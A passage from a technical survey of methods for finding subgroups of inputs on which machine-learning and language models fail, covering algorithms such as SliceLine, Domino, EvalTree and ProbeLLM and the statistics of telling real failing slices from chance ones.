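The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something an expert would recognise. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because the set of all wrong answers has an error rate of 100%.

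The algorithms need a reference answer for every example they search, so they don't remove the work of scoring. They also can't find a subgroup that hardly appears among the scored examples. The slicing functions may use the reference answer too, in which case a user can't use them to check whether a new question belongs to the slice.

### Combinations of recorded attributes

The search is simplest when each example comes with recorded attributes, such as its language or length. With ten yes/no attributes, the definition of a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. Twenty attributes give about 3.5 billion.

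Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, starts with single attributes and adds one condition at a time. It compares the average loss in a slice (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) with the average loss in the remaining examples. If $\psi_S$ and $\psi_{S'}$ are these averages and $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{S'}^2$ the variances, the effect size is

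$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi_S - \psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a chosen threshold and the difference in loss passes a significance test. It ranks slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size. On census data, a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 had an average loss of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. The effect size for that slice was 0.33.

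Once a slice meets the standard, Slice Finder doesn't divide it further. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. Their algorithm instead gives every slice a score and looks for the highest ones. If $\bar{e}_S$ is the error rate in the slice, $\bar{e}$ the overall error rate and $|S|$ the number of examples in the slice, the score is

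$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The weight $\alpha$ has to be above 0.5 because SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, and at 0.5 or below, even a slice containing all the errors can't score above 0. Sagadeeva and Boehm use 0.95 in most of their experiments.

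Suppose the 1,000 inputs are questions in English or Spanish, some with a table, and the rare kind is Spanish questions with a table. In one run, the model makes 49 errors, 30 of them on the rare kind.

| Slice | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 200 | 33 | 16.5% | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| With a table | 250 | 34 | 13.6% | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Spanish with a table | 50 | 30 | 60.0% | 1.61 | 9.7 |
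| Spanish without a table | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | −0.18 | −0.8 |
| English with a table | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | −0.19 | −0.8 |

Spanish questions as a whole make up a fifth of the data and have 3.37 times the overall error rate, so their SliceLine score is 0.95 × 2.37 − 0.05 × 4 = 2.05. SliceLine ranks Spanish questions with a table far higher. With an effect-size threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would report "Spanish" and "with a table" and stop searching, although Spanish questions without a table are no harder than average English ones. A threshold of 0.6 would make it find the combination, but a tester can't know this in advance.

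SliceLine saves work by skipping, or "pruning", combinations that cannot succeed. Adding a condition can only remove examples and errors. By default, a slice must contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. If an attribute applies to only 28 questions, SliceLine can therefore skip every combination that includes it.

SliceLine can also skip combinations because of their scores. Any narrower slice within "English with a table" has at most four errors and at least 32 questions, so its error rate is at most 12.5% and its score is at most −0.04. SliceLine can therefore ignore all such slices without counting their errors.

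Pruning makes the search feasible on very large datasets. One test dataset had 192 million records and about 75.6 million attribute values, but only 209 of them were common enough to form a slice. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six attributes in 42 minutes on a computer cluster.

The minimum size can also exclude a real failure. Gemini made errors on the harvest problem with the pair 35 × 43, which appears in only 150 versions. SliceLine's default minimum there would be 810, so it would never report this pair.

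Free text usually has at most a few simple recorded attributes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label each text by any criterion the tester names, but the tester still has to think of the criterion.

### Searching by similarity

Other algorithms group inputs by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the inputs. Similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings can come from a hidden layer of the tested model or from a separate model.

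Clustering data by similarity alone is a poor way to find errors. When Chung and colleagues clustered their data without using the model's errors, the clusters' average effect size was around 0. Sohoni and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect better results from clustering the tested model's own features. A classifier's final answer depends only on the features in its last hidden layer, so if two subclasses with the same label had identical distributions of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subclasses are to separate.

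The George method clusters the examples of each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subclasses on which the model did badly. George therefore divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. On four image tasks, accuracy on the worst cluster was a closer estimate of accuracy on the worst true subclass than overall accuracy was, with a gap less than half as large on average. George then uses the clusters to train a better model.

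d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search directly for regions with high loss. The Spotlight places a centre $\mu$ in the embedding space and gives each example $i$ the weight

$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the example's embedding and a larger $\tau$ makes the region smaller. The program adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, it could settle on a single bad example. To find another region, it reduces the loss of the examples it has already covered and repeats the search.

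One test used 20,000 Amazon reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model that others had trained to classify English sentences as positive or negative. The first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. This systematic error affects only the positive Spanish reviews, since "negative" is correct for the others. Nearly all of the reviews with the highest individual losses were labelling mistakes, such as a review that called a CD "a waste of money" but came with four or five stars. Someone who read only those reviews would have missed the error on Spanish ones.

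The results were less clear on chest X-rays and on questions about Wikipedia articles. d'Eon and colleagues warn that the method can reveal systematic errors but can't prove that a model has none.

### Domino's mixture model

George and the Spotlight usually need access to the tested model's hidden layers, which companies often don't provide. Domino can instead use an embedding from another model. For images, Eyuboglu and colleagues used Domino with CLIP, which places pictures and written descriptions in the same embedding space.

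Domino assumes that each example belongs to one of $\bar{k}$ groups. Group $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the examples, and its embeddings follow a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$ with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$. Each group also has its own probabilities for the reference answers, $p_j(y)$, and for the model's answers, $\hat{p}_j(\hat{y})$. If $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, the program looks for the groups that maximise

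$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; \hat{p}_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}$$

The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each example belongs to and updating the groups. Each group tends to contain one type of error, such as healthy patients whom the model classified as ill. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the answers count compared with the embedding.

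Open questions have no fixed list of answers, so a tester would have to simplify the model, for instance by recording only whether each answer was right. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 2% of answers are wrong in group A and 60% in group B. The language model answers a question wrongly, and the question's embedding is ten times as likely under A as under B. The probability that the question belongs to B is 9% with $\gamma = 0$, 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) or 75% with $\gamma = 1$, and 99% with $\gamma = 2$. A high $\gamma$ therefore collects errors efficiently but may put unrelated questions into the same group.

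Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a known failing slice. Most settings used photographs or X-rays, and some used recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice: rare subclasses, subclasses with many wrong labels, and cases that broke a correlation the model might have relied on. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

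The main measure of success was precision, the share of the top ten examples in the discovered slice that belong to the planted one. An algorithm can therefore score well by finding only ten members of a subgroup of 500. The planted slices also came from existing labels, so people had already named them. Slices that nobody has thought of could be harder to find.

Domino's advantage was largest for rare and mislabelled subclasses in photographs, where it had about twice the precision of the next-best method, George, when both used the same embeddings. For broken correlations, however, Domino did worse than a simple baseline that grouped examples only by reference answer and model answer.

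### Later algorithms

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, made coherence part of what the algorithm maximises. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

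If each member has an average of six nearest neighbours inside the slice, its compactness is 6. The algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the importance of coherence. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small.

PlaneSpot, from 2023, also clusters embeddings and errors together. Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three earlier algorithms on 886 public settings from the Domino benchmark. The table gives the share of the top ten examples that belonged to the planted slice.

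| Algorithm | Broken correlations | Rare subclasses | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD was best in all three categories, but about four or five of its top ten examples came from outside the planted slice. It also had the highest compactness, which is weaker evidence because the algorithm maximises it.

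Yu and colleagues also tested MCSD on text, with a BERT model that classified online comments as toxic or not. The model correctly classified 61.2% of all comments labelled toxic, but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found and 56.1% of those in Domino's slice. Most comments in MCSD's slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the model too readily treats such comments as harmless. Some of the labels may be wrong instead, since a comment that defends a minority would not usually be considered toxic, and wrong labels could produce the same slice.

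These algorithms are still applied mainly to medical imaging. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version of Domino that forms groups without reference answers, which are needed only to measure each group's accuracy. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some groups and around 90% in most. The gaps in accuracy were smaller when the X-rays were grouped by recorded attributes, and the groups Domino found didn't correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity.

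In a skin cancer dataset, the algorithm found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%. The model must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. The algorithm groups images partly by the model's prediction, and malignant lesions are rare, so a group of "malignant" predictions would contain mostly false alarms anyway. The low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the images have a common cause of failure, though the images in many of the discovered groups did share visual features such as colour or size.

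*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups examples by a model's scores for concepts that people can understand, instead of by an ordinary embedding. This should make the groups easier to interpret if the concepts include whatever causes the errors.

### Asking a person about selected examples

All these algorithms work without human help until someone inspects the result. Zhang and colleagues propose Active Slice Discovery, which involves a person during the search. The person first marks a few examples as belonging to a slice or not. A classifier learns from these labels and selects another example for the person to judge, commonly the one it is least certain about. This repeats until the person has made a set number of judgements.

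The researchers tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset. They represented each comment either by a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B or by the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden state as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The next table gives the highest accuracy in predicting which comments belonged to one slice, called "disagree".

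| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Hidden state | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result needed only 250 of 12,504 available labels, or 2%. Selecting uncertain examples also worked better than selecting examples at random. But the neural network required careful tuning. The figures are also the highest reached on the test data, so a tester who had to decide when to stop would probably do somewhat worse.

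The 85.8% measures how well the classifier recognised members of the slice, not how often the language model was wrong on them. It also depends on how common the slice is. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 80%.

People had defined all the groups beforehand, and the dataset's labels replaced a person's answers to the queries. The experiment shows how many labels a program needs to learn to recognise a known group, but doesn't test whether a person would notice an unknown pattern after seeing a few errors. A few hundred labels were enough for groups with characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. In the same type of setup, results for some groups based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

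### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is a list of examples, and someone has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get this right. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and generated 60 slices, 20 each from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that selected misclassified photos at random. All the photos in a slice contained the same kind of object, such as a train or broccoli.

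Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, a student saw 20 photos and wrote one hypothesis about where the model did badly. The researchers then looked for photos that matched each description. They could check 136 of the 180 hypotheses on at least 15 photos, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object.

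| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photos that matched the hypothesis (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen errors, but PlaneSpot did not. Even with random errors, about a third of the hypotheses were correct, so part of the success came from the students' own sense of what makes a photo difficult.

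How well a description fitted the slice did not indicate whether it was correct. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses for the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause this by selecting errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes and also 30% of the 200 giraffes standing in shade. An algorithm could select 20 of the 60 shaded giraffes that the model missed. All 20 photos would be errors that fit the description "giraffes in shade", even though the model misses shaded giraffes no more often than giraffes in general.

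The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different hypotheses for 30%. The study was small and used photographs, which people can understand quickly. d'Eon and colleagues had trouble finding patterns in reviews by reading them, so they used lists of unusually frequent words instead. Language models can now write descriptions of slices, but a description still needs checking on examples outside the slice.

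### Causes that the embedding leaves out

An algorithm that searches by similarity can find a failing subgroup only if the embedding places the subgroup's members near one another. In the Domino experiments with trained models and photographs, replacing the tested model's features with those of CLIP or another large image model raised precision by nearly 15 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for subgroups in which a correlation did not hold, probably because a model that relies on a correlation also represents it internally.

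*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why a network's features can leave out the cause of an error. Training favors features that omit details irrelevant to the task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If such a detail still causes errors, clustering the features may not reveal it.

Text embeddings raise a similar problem. GPT-5's two mistakes about cold cities may have the same cause, but a general-purpose text embedding would probably place the question about London and Montreal near other city comparisons and the one about Ulaanbaatar and Paris near questions about moving abroad. Recorded attributes could connect the two questions, but only if someone had recorded whether the colder city was farther south.

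### Stable and unstable errors in one slice

Most of the models in these experiments were classifiers that give the same answer every time they get the same input, apart from rounding, so their errors were stable almost by definition. A language model with sampling turned on can answer the same input differently each time. If a tester runs each input only once, the search algorithm receives a list of wrong answers with no information about which would recur.

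Suppose two groups of 50 questions both have an error rate of 60%. In the first, the model always gives the same wrong answer to 30 questions and always answers the other 20 correctly. In the second, every question has a 60% chance of a wrong answer in each run. A single run produces about 30 errors in each group and doesn't show which errors repeat. From that run, SliceLine would give the groups about the same score, and Domino could not use repetition to tell them apart.

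Over five runs, 30 questions in the first group are wrong every time. In the second group, each question has a $0.6^5$, or 8%, chance of being wrong in all five runs, so only about four questions are wrong every time.

The tester needs to rerun only the inputs that the model got wrong the first time. In the example with 1,000 inputs, running each of those 49 four more times takes 196 extra runs. The 19 unstable errors would almost certainly drop out, since the chance that one of those inputs fails four more times is 0.02⁴. A search that counts only the 30 remaining errors gives a lift of 60 percentage points for Spanish questions with a table, and an error rate of zero everywhere else.

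## Describing failing subgroups in words and generating new test cases

When the inputs are text, researchers now often use a language model, rather than people, to work out what the examples in a slice have in common. Their methods mostly follow the same steps. A program collects wrong answers and groups them. A language model reads some answers from each group and writes a short description, such as "questions in Spanish that include a table". The tester then finds or generates new inputs that fit the description and measures how often the tested model gets them wrong.

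Without that last step, a description can fit every failure and still be misleading. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, "questions in Spanish" fits all 30 stable errors as well as "questions in Spanish that include a table" does, so someone who read only the failures could not tell which description was better.

Early methods of this kind dealt with text classifiers. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presented PREMISE, which searches for a short, non-repetitive set of word combinations that distinguish a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. DISCERN (Menon and Srivastava, 2024), cited in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), describes a text classifier's systematic errors in ordinary language.

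### A tree of capabilities

In *EVALTREE*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) group the questions in an existing benchmark before looking at any errors. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill the question requires, leaving out the question's details. A clustering algorithm then uses embeddings of these phrases to divide the questions into two to ten groups, whichever number separates them best. It divides each group again in the same way until no useful division remains. Finally, GPT-4o mini summarises each group's skills in one phrase, working up from single questions to the largest groups.

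The tester then calculates the model's accuracy at every node of this tree. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

To turn the tree into a list of weaknesses, the tester chooses an accuracy threshold $\tau$. If the model answers $k$ of a node's $n$ questions correctly, the program calculates how likely so few right answers would be at a true accuracy of $\tau$:

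$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\tau^i(1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

The node passes if this probability is below 5%. With a threshold of 40%, a node with 30 questions passes if the model gets seven right (4.4%), but not if it gets eight right (9.4%). EvalTree accepts nodes with as few as five questions, but at this threshold a node needs at least six to pass, because the probability of getting all five wrong is 7.8%.

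A node goes on the list only if all its direct sub-nodes with at least 20 questions also pass the same test. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, the program searches further down the tree and might report only "abstract algebra". Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of nodes they test, so some nodes may be listed by chance.

Grouping the questions first avoids the problem with slices made by selecting errors that Johnson and colleagues described, because each node contains both the questions the model got right and those it got wrong.

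### Checking the list of weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff prompts GPT-4o with 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, and has it list 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval uses a language model to derive 20 skills from the whole benchmark and assigns each question to two of them. Both methods then keep the descriptions for which the tested model's accuracy is lowest.

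In the first comparison, GPT-4o mini judged which questions in a separate set matched each description. The tested models did worst on the questions that matched EvalTree's descriptions. TextDiff's list for Llama 3.1 8B included a plausible description that failed this check, "properties of matrices and determinants". The model answered 60% of the matching questions correctly, compared with 48.7% of the whole set. Results for individual descriptions are uncertain because some descriptions probably matched very few questions. Accuracies such as 11.11% and 16.67% could mean one right answer in nine or in six.

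A real model's true weaknesses are unknown, so the second comparison used a simulated model. The researchers wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and gave them to the simulated model. It had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that involved none of them. In one version, each weakness a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, so a question that involved one weakness had a 14% chance of a correct answer.

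The results below are for lists of ten descriptions. Precision is the average share of a description's questions that involved a planted weakness, and recall is the average share of a planted weakness's questions that the list covered. F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

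QualEval covered nearly everything because its descriptions were broad. One was "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", which fits a large part of any mathematics test. EvalTree missed more of the planted weaknesses, but its descriptions were more specific.

The third comparison tested whether the descriptions help improve a model. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 training questions and answers based on the listed weaknesses. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain was 2.5 times as large as the gain from training on questions based on a general description of the benchmark. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a programming model, improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a set of data science tasks.

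The gains can depend on how the program builds the tree. When Zeng and colleagues used another clustering method, accuracy rose slightly on MATH, to 52.9%, but fell to 33.4% on DS-1000, reducing the gain there from 7.7 points to 4.2.

A low score can also reveal a fault in the scoring. EvalTree found a group of sensitive conversations in Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on models' answers, where GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. A moderation program flagged 19.5% of the requests in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it 87% of the time. GPT-4 may have ranked low because it refused toxic requests.

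### Searching for new failures

EvalTree can find only weaknesses that the benchmark's questions cover. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with benchmark questions but has a language model, usually GPT-5.2, write new ones. It first collects some failures, then extends the search in two ways. The broad search shows GPT-5.2 representative questions from the topics already covered and asks it for a question on a different topic. The local search changes a detail of an existing question, such as a name or an attribute, to see whether similar questions also fail.

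The program stores the questions in two trees, one for each kind of search, and uses a formula to decide which question to build on next. For a question $v$ with parent $u$, let $N(v)$ be the number of new questions generated from $v$ or its descendants, $E(v)$ the number of those that the tested model failed, and $N(u)$ the corresponding total for the parent. The program chooses the question with the highest value of

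$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

The first term favours questions that have often led to failures, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. Suppose one question has led to six failures in ten attempts and another to one failure in two. With $\beta = 1$, the values are 1.10 and 1.61, so the program chooses the second question. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are 0.65 and 0.61, so it chooses the first.

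GPT-5.2 can search the web and run Python code to write questions and check their reference answers. It then judges whether the tested model's answer matches the reference.

### Describing where the failures stop

To group the failures, GPT-5.2 writes a short account of what went wrong in each one. An embedding model represents each account together with its question, so the groups depend on the type of mistake as well as the topic. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves out failures that don't belong to any.

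A language model describes each sufficiently large group of failures using three kinds of examples. Failures near the group's centre show the typical mistake, and those near its edge show how far the mistake extends. For each edge failure, the program also finds the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which shows where the mistake stops.

Suppose a group's central failures all compare the latitudes of a cold North American city and a milder European one. A language model given only these failures might write "fails to compare latitudes". That description is too broad if the nearest success is a comparison of Oslo and Madrid. Oslo is both colder and further north, which suggests a narrower description, "fails when the colder city is further south".

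Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, generating 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, or 500 per model. Depending on the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B failed 71–90% of its questions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 31–46%. On the same benchmarks, Llama failed 38–67% of the questions generated by an earlier method, AutoDetect, and 35–46% of those generated by another, PAIR. PAIR was designed to make models break their safety rules, so it isn't a close comparison. These rates measure how well a method finds failures, not how often the models fail in ordinary use.

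ProbeLLM also found more groups than the existing benchmarks did: 11 rather than two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 rather than four for Llama 3.1 8B. But 32% to 51% of failures belonged to no group, and so had no description, in the five models for which the paper gives this figure. Each question cost less than $0.10 on average, so a full search of 500 questions would cost less than $50.

The paper proves that the local search will find a failure mode with high probability, but the proof sets a low standard by requiring only one further failure as confirmation. If each variant of a failed question fails with probability at least $p$, then at least one of $n$ variants fails with probability at least $1-(1-p)^n$. A model that failed 10% of all questions, with no weak subgroup, would meet this standard 88% of the time with 20 variants.

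### Checks by people

Four doctoral students and one undergraduate reviewed samples of ProbeLLM's output. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they always agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether the tested model's answer matched the reference answer. They also saw sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. They picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which is good evidence that the groups are coherent.

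Even a small share of wrong reference answers can matter for strong models. If 6.4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly will appear to fail them. This could account for up to about one in six failures for gpt-oss-20b, which failed 37% of its questions on average, but at most one in 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80%.

The problem may be worse with a weaker generator. Huang and colleagues repeated the search on four benchmarks, using two other models to write the questions. The table shows the average failure rates.

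| Tested model | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

The tested models failed more of the questions written by Llama 3.3 70B, the weaker of the two generators. Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method works with different generators and finds more with stronger ones, but the second claim doesn't fit this difference. Some of Llama's questions may have been ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. The human review didn't compare the generators, so we can't tell whether such flaws explain the difference.

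The five reviewers also rated the written descriptions, with average scores of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But they compared each description only with failures from its group, so the ratings don't measure whether a description also fits many questions that the model answers correctly. Testing this would require new questions that fit the finished description, and the paper reports no such test.

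### Kinds of text on which two models differ

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compare two models on existing text instead of looking for wrong answers. For each word, they record the probability each model assigns to it given the preceding text. The model that assigns the higher probability predicted the word better, so the comparison needs no reference answers beyond the text itself.

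The researchers combine the two models' probabilities for each word with an embedding of the word in its context, then train a sparse autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder has 3,000 features, of which about 50 are active for an average word. For each feature, the program collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then describes the words for each remaining feature and checks its description in a second step. The researchers correct or discard descriptions that don't fit.

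The experiments tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse than the original model at predicting the text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them. One of these was the word "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were", to which the chat version typically gave a probability 0.14 higher than the original did. The larger Llama and OLMo models were better at unusual spellings and dialect.

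Two models can also have similar average performance even though each does better on different inputs. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B were almost equally good overall, but they differed on more features than any other kind of pair. Many of these features concerned formatting, such as tabs before quoted speech.

Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether such differences also appear when models write freely. They made eight predictions about the 13-billion-parameter versions, such as that Llama would write more tabs. In 500 texts from each model, six predictions held at the 5% significance level, but only three would remain significant after the simplest correction for running eight tests.

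The method is useful for suggesting what to test, but a lower probability for a word isn't an error in an answer. The features also varied when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, so a feature missing from one run may appear in another.

### Inserting a described failure

A more direct way to test a description is to change the inputs and check whether the errors change as the description predicts. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) first has a language model compare failed solutions with reference solutions and describe the causes of failure for a group of similar problems. It then inserts each cause into problems that the tested model solved, and removes or simplifies it in problems that the model failed. If a change affects the correct answer, *TRUE* recalculates that answer.

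Several causes may occur together, so the program tries different combinations and calculates a Shapley value for each cause, which is the cause's average effect over all the orders in which the causes could be added. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when neither cause A nor cause B is present, 50% with only A, 80% with only B, and 30% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 40 points if B is absent and by 50 if B is present, so A's value is 45 points. B's value is 15 points, and the two values add up to the full drop of 60 points.

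In one group of school mathematics problems, the largest value was 0.37, for "area calculation". In a group of programs with loops, it was 0.27, for "unconditional update". A high value shows that the inserted change makes problems harder, but not necessarily for the reason in the description. Adding an area calculation also lengthens a problem, and another extra step might have the same effect. Inserting an unrelated step of similar length would help distinguish the effect of the area calculation from that of the added length, but Yang reports no such control.

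The number of combinations doubles with each added cause. Yang uses five causes, which give 32 combinations, while 20 causes would give more than a million.

### Real use, shared errors and repeated runs

The four methods differ in what their authors checked.

| Method | Test of the descriptions | Inputs | Reference answers | Repeated runs on one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | Accuracy on separate questions that fit | Existing benchmarks and chats | Benchmark answers, or a model's verdict for chats | No |
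| ProbeLLM | Ratings by five people who saw failures only | Generated | GPT-5.2 with tools, with a sample reviewed by people | No |
| BehaviorBox | Second reading of the examples, and eight predictions about new text | Existing text | Not needed | Not needed to read probabilities |
| TRUE | Inserting and removing the described cause | Altered benchmark problems | Recalculated after changes | No |

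Generated questions can reveal real errors that affect very few people. One of the groups that ProbeLLM found for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail in a specialised kind of spectroscopy. To learn how much a failure matters, a tester would have to search real logs for inputs that fit its description. EvalTree comes closest to this. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from real conversations in the WildChat collection, then used it to sort conversations from two other collections. The tested model generally did worse on the conversations that fell under nodes where it had been weak.

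When a language model writes the reference answers, any error it shares with the tested model is marked correct. This risk is greatest when a model tests itself. In a comparison of OpenAI models, probably with GPT-5.2 writing the questions, ProbeLLM found five groups of failures for GPT-5.2. It found ten when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. For Ministral 8B, it found 16 groups with GPT-5.2 writing the questions, 13 with Claude and 14 with Llama, so GPT-5.2 wasn't generally worse at finding groups. GPT-5.2 may have missed some of its own errors, although numbers this small could also differ by chance. Web search and Python reduce the risk for facts and calculations, but they help less if the model misunderstands its own question.

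None of these papers reruns the tested model on a failed input to see whether the same wrong answer comes back. Yang tests only the stability of the descriptions, by repeating the analysis on smaller samples of problems, and finds mostly the same causes, though often in a different order of importance. Zeng and colleagues generate their models' answers to MATH at temperature 0, so they can't tell an answer with a probability of 51% from one with a probability of 100%.

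Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a set of cases on which the model fails consistently, but their program asks each question only once. In their test, gpt-oss-20b failed roughly 185 of its 500 questions, so running each failed question four more times, as in the example with 1,000 inputs, would take about 740 more answers.

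## Telling a real failing subgroup from a chance one

A program that compares many slices and returns the one with the highest error rate will always return a slice, even if the model's errors follow no pattern. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any input wrongly, and a tester divides 1,000 inputs into 40 slices of 25. A typical slice contains two or three errors. Any particular slice has only a 3.3% chance of containing six or more, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 40 does. The tester will therefore probably find a slice with an error rate of 24% or higher, even though its inputs are no harder than the rest.

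Testing each slice for significance still flags some slices by chance. At the 5% level, a test flags about one in 20 slices that have no real problem, so testing 40 such slices produces two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%.

*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of more than 17,000 patients in which aspirin clearly reduced deaths in the month after a suspected heart attack, from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with it and 147 without it, but it seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns.

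### Testing one slice by shuffling

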